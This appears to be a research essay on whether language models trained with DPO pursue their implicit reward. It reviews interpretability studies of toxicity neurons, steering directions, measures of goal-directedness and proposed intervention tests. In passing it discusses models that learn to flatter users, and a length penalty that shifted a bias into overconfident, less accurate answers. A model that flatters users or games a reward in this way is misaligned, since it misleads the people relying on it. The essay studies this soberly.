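Turner (2022) argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it, and that we shouldn't assume the resulting agent seeks reward. His argument applies at least as well to DPO, because the policy never receives the implicit reward as an input. The training program computes the reward outside the network, and the reference model isn't running when the finished model answers a user. To compute its own implicit reward, the network would have to estimate how likely the reference model was to write the same response,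 which the DPO loss doesn't require. The network seems more likely to represent something the labelers cared about, such as politeness.

The mathematics also has an interpretation that involves no goal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference*, treat the reference model as a prior, a set of initial probabilities. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as evidence about which responses are good, and Bayes' rule combines the two to give the optimal policy. In the flattery example, the prior odds of a flattering response are 4 to 1. The evidence favors responses without flattery by a factor of 1.7, which reduces the odds to 7 to 3.

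On the Bayesian reading, the implicit reward divided by β is the log of the factor by which the evidence changed a response's probability. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer a description in terms of goals. DPO models could still have goals, since a goal-directed system and a Bayesian one could produce identical probabilities.

### What DPO changes inside a network

The best-studied case is toxicity. Language models keep a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Many of the additions come from neurons in the MLP layers, each of which adds a fixed output vector in proportion to its activation.

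In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to recognize toxic text from the residual stream of GPT-2-medium. They then looked for neurons whose output vectors point in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Many of the vectors they found promote insults and swear words.

Training a language model with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations lowered its automated toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights barely changed, and the neurons that promote toxic text kept their output vectors. These neurons became less active because small changes in many earlier neurons shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them.

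To confirm this, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten, so that the neurons responded more strongly. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. This is good causal evidence, and it suggests that DPO taught the model to steer around a trigger. It doesn't suggest that the model calculates how good a response is. The setup may have made the mechanism look neater than usual, though, because the same classifier that located the toxic neurons had also guided the generation of the toxic training examples. (The conference version of Lee and colleagues' paper also covers Llama-2-7B.)

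Later work found this explanation incomplete. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to switching off toxic neurons, and reports that DPO also makes "anti-toxic" neurons more active. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested four models with activation patching, which copies internal activity from one model into another. They set selected neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO, then measured how toxic the output was.

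| Model | Before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups of neurons patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest comes from tiny shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to toxicity after DPO than before, and the others contributed more. The table divides the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether their output vectors point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activity was positive or negative before DPO. In two of the models, patching reduced toxicity more than DPO itself did, probably because it left out the neurons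 that contributed more to toxicity after DPO.

Yang and colleagues also reproduced DPO's effect on toxicity without using the DPO model. They changed the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, choosing the sign of each change according to whether the neuron's output vector points toward toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models, although it lowered a measure of text quality more. "Shift everything slightly away from toxicity" is therefore a good short description of DPO's effect on toxicity in these models. The experiments don't show whether the edit also reproduces the rest of the log ratio, such as how much more likely DPO made one polite answer than another.

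### Whether DPO adds a single direction

*D-STEER* (Raina, 2025) reports that DPO's changes in a network's upper layers lie mostly along one direction. If DPO's changes could be described this simply in general, the network might contain something close to a reward signal. The paper also concludes that DPO teaches models "how to act aligned, not what to believe", but the finding doesn't establish this, since a change along one direction could affect either a model's behavior or its beliefs.

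There is some mathematical support for the idea of a single direction. *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from the inner product that gives each token its logit. On this account, DPO's effect on the last hidden representation is approximately the addition of a fixed vector $d$, as long as the changes are small enough to treat as linear. If that were all DPO did, the difference between the implicit rewards of two possible next tokens $u$ and $v$ would be

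$$\hat r(u) - \hat r(v) = \beta\, \langle W_u - W_v,\; d \rangle$$

where $W_u$ and $W_v$ are the tokens' weight vectors in the last layer. The context doesn't appear in this formula, so every token would carry a fixed bonus or penalty wherever it occurred. A real DPO model is more discriminating. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment with altered summaries, the tokens for a wrong salary stood out because the post gave a different figure, not because the number was bad in itself. *MetaSteer* makes the same point about the approximation, that it cannot represent arbitrary behavior that depends on context.

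In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) set the output of one attention head or other component to zero and measured whether the model's preference for the desired behavior rose or fell. On a single input, some components supported the preferred behavior while others worked against it. DPO substantially reorganized these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but some opposition could remain. In such a network, the model favors the preferred answer because the combined effect of many components has changed, and no single component needs to compute a reward.

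Results from one network may not carry over to another. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared models from the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families and found that the same training method can have different internal effects across them. In Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, DPO reduced linear separability, which measures how easily a linear classifier can tell groups of internal states apart. We would expect DPO to increase separability if it had built a clean internal signal for preferred text, though a messier signal could still exist.

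### Looking for the reward itself

Most of this work relates internal changes to a behavior such as toxicity rather than to the implicit reward. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, came closer by training classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity, what kind of feedback a text would have received. They used four small models trained with DPO. One task used preferences for helpful and harmless answers, and the other used preferences for toxic answers.

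For each example, another language model rewrote a text in positive, neutral and negative versions. Marks and colleagues measured how far the network's internal activity on the positive and negative versions was from its activity on the neutral one, and treated this distance as the feedback implicit in the network. The distance isn't the log ratio, and it may have little to do with DPO. A pretrained model already represents the difference between kind and abusive text, so a classifier could succeed even if DPO had added no reward computation. A stronger test would be to predict the log ratio itself and check whether the same classifier does equally well on the reference model.

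Wang and colleagues show that logits can be read as estimates of future implicit reward, up to a constant for each context. For differences between tokens, this again follows from algebra. But the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the probabilities, could carry extra information about how promising an unfinished text is. Wang and colleagues report that this measure gives similar assessments of unfinished texts across models, and they call the evidence indirect. The similarity is some support, but it could also come from shared training data or from some texts being more predictable.

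### Predicting behavior on new prompts

The claim that the policy pursues its implicit reward would be informative if the reward helped us predict something we didn't already know. Computing the log ratio on a new prompt doesn't count, because that requires running the policy, and its probabilities are already enough to predict what it will write. A prediction has to start from a description written in advance, such as "training made the policy favor answers that agree with the user". We could then test that description on new prompts against a simpler rule, such as that the policy behaves like the reference model. Such a description can easily fail, as "favors agreement" did on the paraphrases in the Persona experiment.

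The test also has to include text that the policy writes itself. Lamparth and colleagues study the removal of one bias from a reward, such as a preference for long answers. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether the bias is gone or has moved to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. In one of their experiments, a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened the answers of Llama-3.2-3B but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

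That experiment used an explicit reward model, but their theory also covers DPO. The descriptions "favors short answers" and "favors confident answers" could both fit the same stored pairs but predict different behavior when the policy writes its own answers. To tell which description is right, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking several features at once in the policy's own output.

### Finding a description simpler than the policy

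The implicit reward is as complicated as the two networks that define it. Describing the policy in terms of goals is useful only if the description is much simpler than those networks and still accounts for most of what training changed.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a way to measure this. They ask how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it noisily maximizes a given utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. For a DPO model, the natural baseline is the reference model, not random action. Given a simple candidate reward $u$, we can then calculate the share of the change that it explains:

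$$\frac{\max_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log q_\lambda(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]}{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}, \qquad q_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda u(x,y)}$$

Here $q_\lambda$ is the policy we would expect if training had favored $u$ with strength λ. The implicit reward always scores 100%, which restates the proof of optimality. The score is more interesting for a short description.

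Suppose DPO lowered the share of flattering answers from 80% to 70% and raised the share of long answers from 50% to 80%, with the two features independent. The KL divergence is 0.028 for flattery and 0.193 for length, or 0.221 in total. "Avoids flattery" accounts for 13% of what training changed, and "writes long answers" for 87%. This might surprise a developer who had collected the preferences to reduce flattery.

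*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) describes a small add-on that steers a language model by strengthening or weakening internal features with recognizable meanings. After preference training, the add-on relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, compared with features for concepts such as honesty. Full DPO might teach a model something else, but the result suggests that "values tidy formatting" could describe the effect of preference training better than "values honesty".

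The number of trained weights is another rough measure of simplicity. Zhang and colleagues froze a model and trained only small adjustments at a few points inside it. With between 256 and 16,384 trained numbers, these models could compete with DPO models on factual answering, sentiment and summarization, although the two kinds of model differed in training data and computing budget. The result still shows that a very small change can produce much of the target behavior, at least on narrow tasks, but it doesn't show that DPO makes the same change.

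### Intervening on the network

Even a short description that predicts a model's behavior well might describe a habit rather than a goal. To show that a model has a goal, researchers would need to find where the network represents how well a response serves that goal, change the representation, and see whether the output changes as predicted. A random change of the same size should not have this effect.

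Existing interventions establish less than this. The seven neurons that brought back GPT-2's toxicity affect how readily the model produces toxic words, which is different from how it evaluates them. Zhang and colleagues found cases in which disabling a single component reversed the model's choice, but a component can influence a choice without representing its value. For example, disabling a component that carries basic information about the question could also reverse the choice.

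A better experiment would separate the goal from the usual way of achieving it. Suppose a model flatters users, and researchers have found an internal feature that tracks whether the user will be pleased. They could then set that feature to indicate that this user dislikes praise. If the model aims to please, it should stop flattering and try something else, perhaps blunt criticism. If it has only learned to produce flattering phrases, it should keep flattering.
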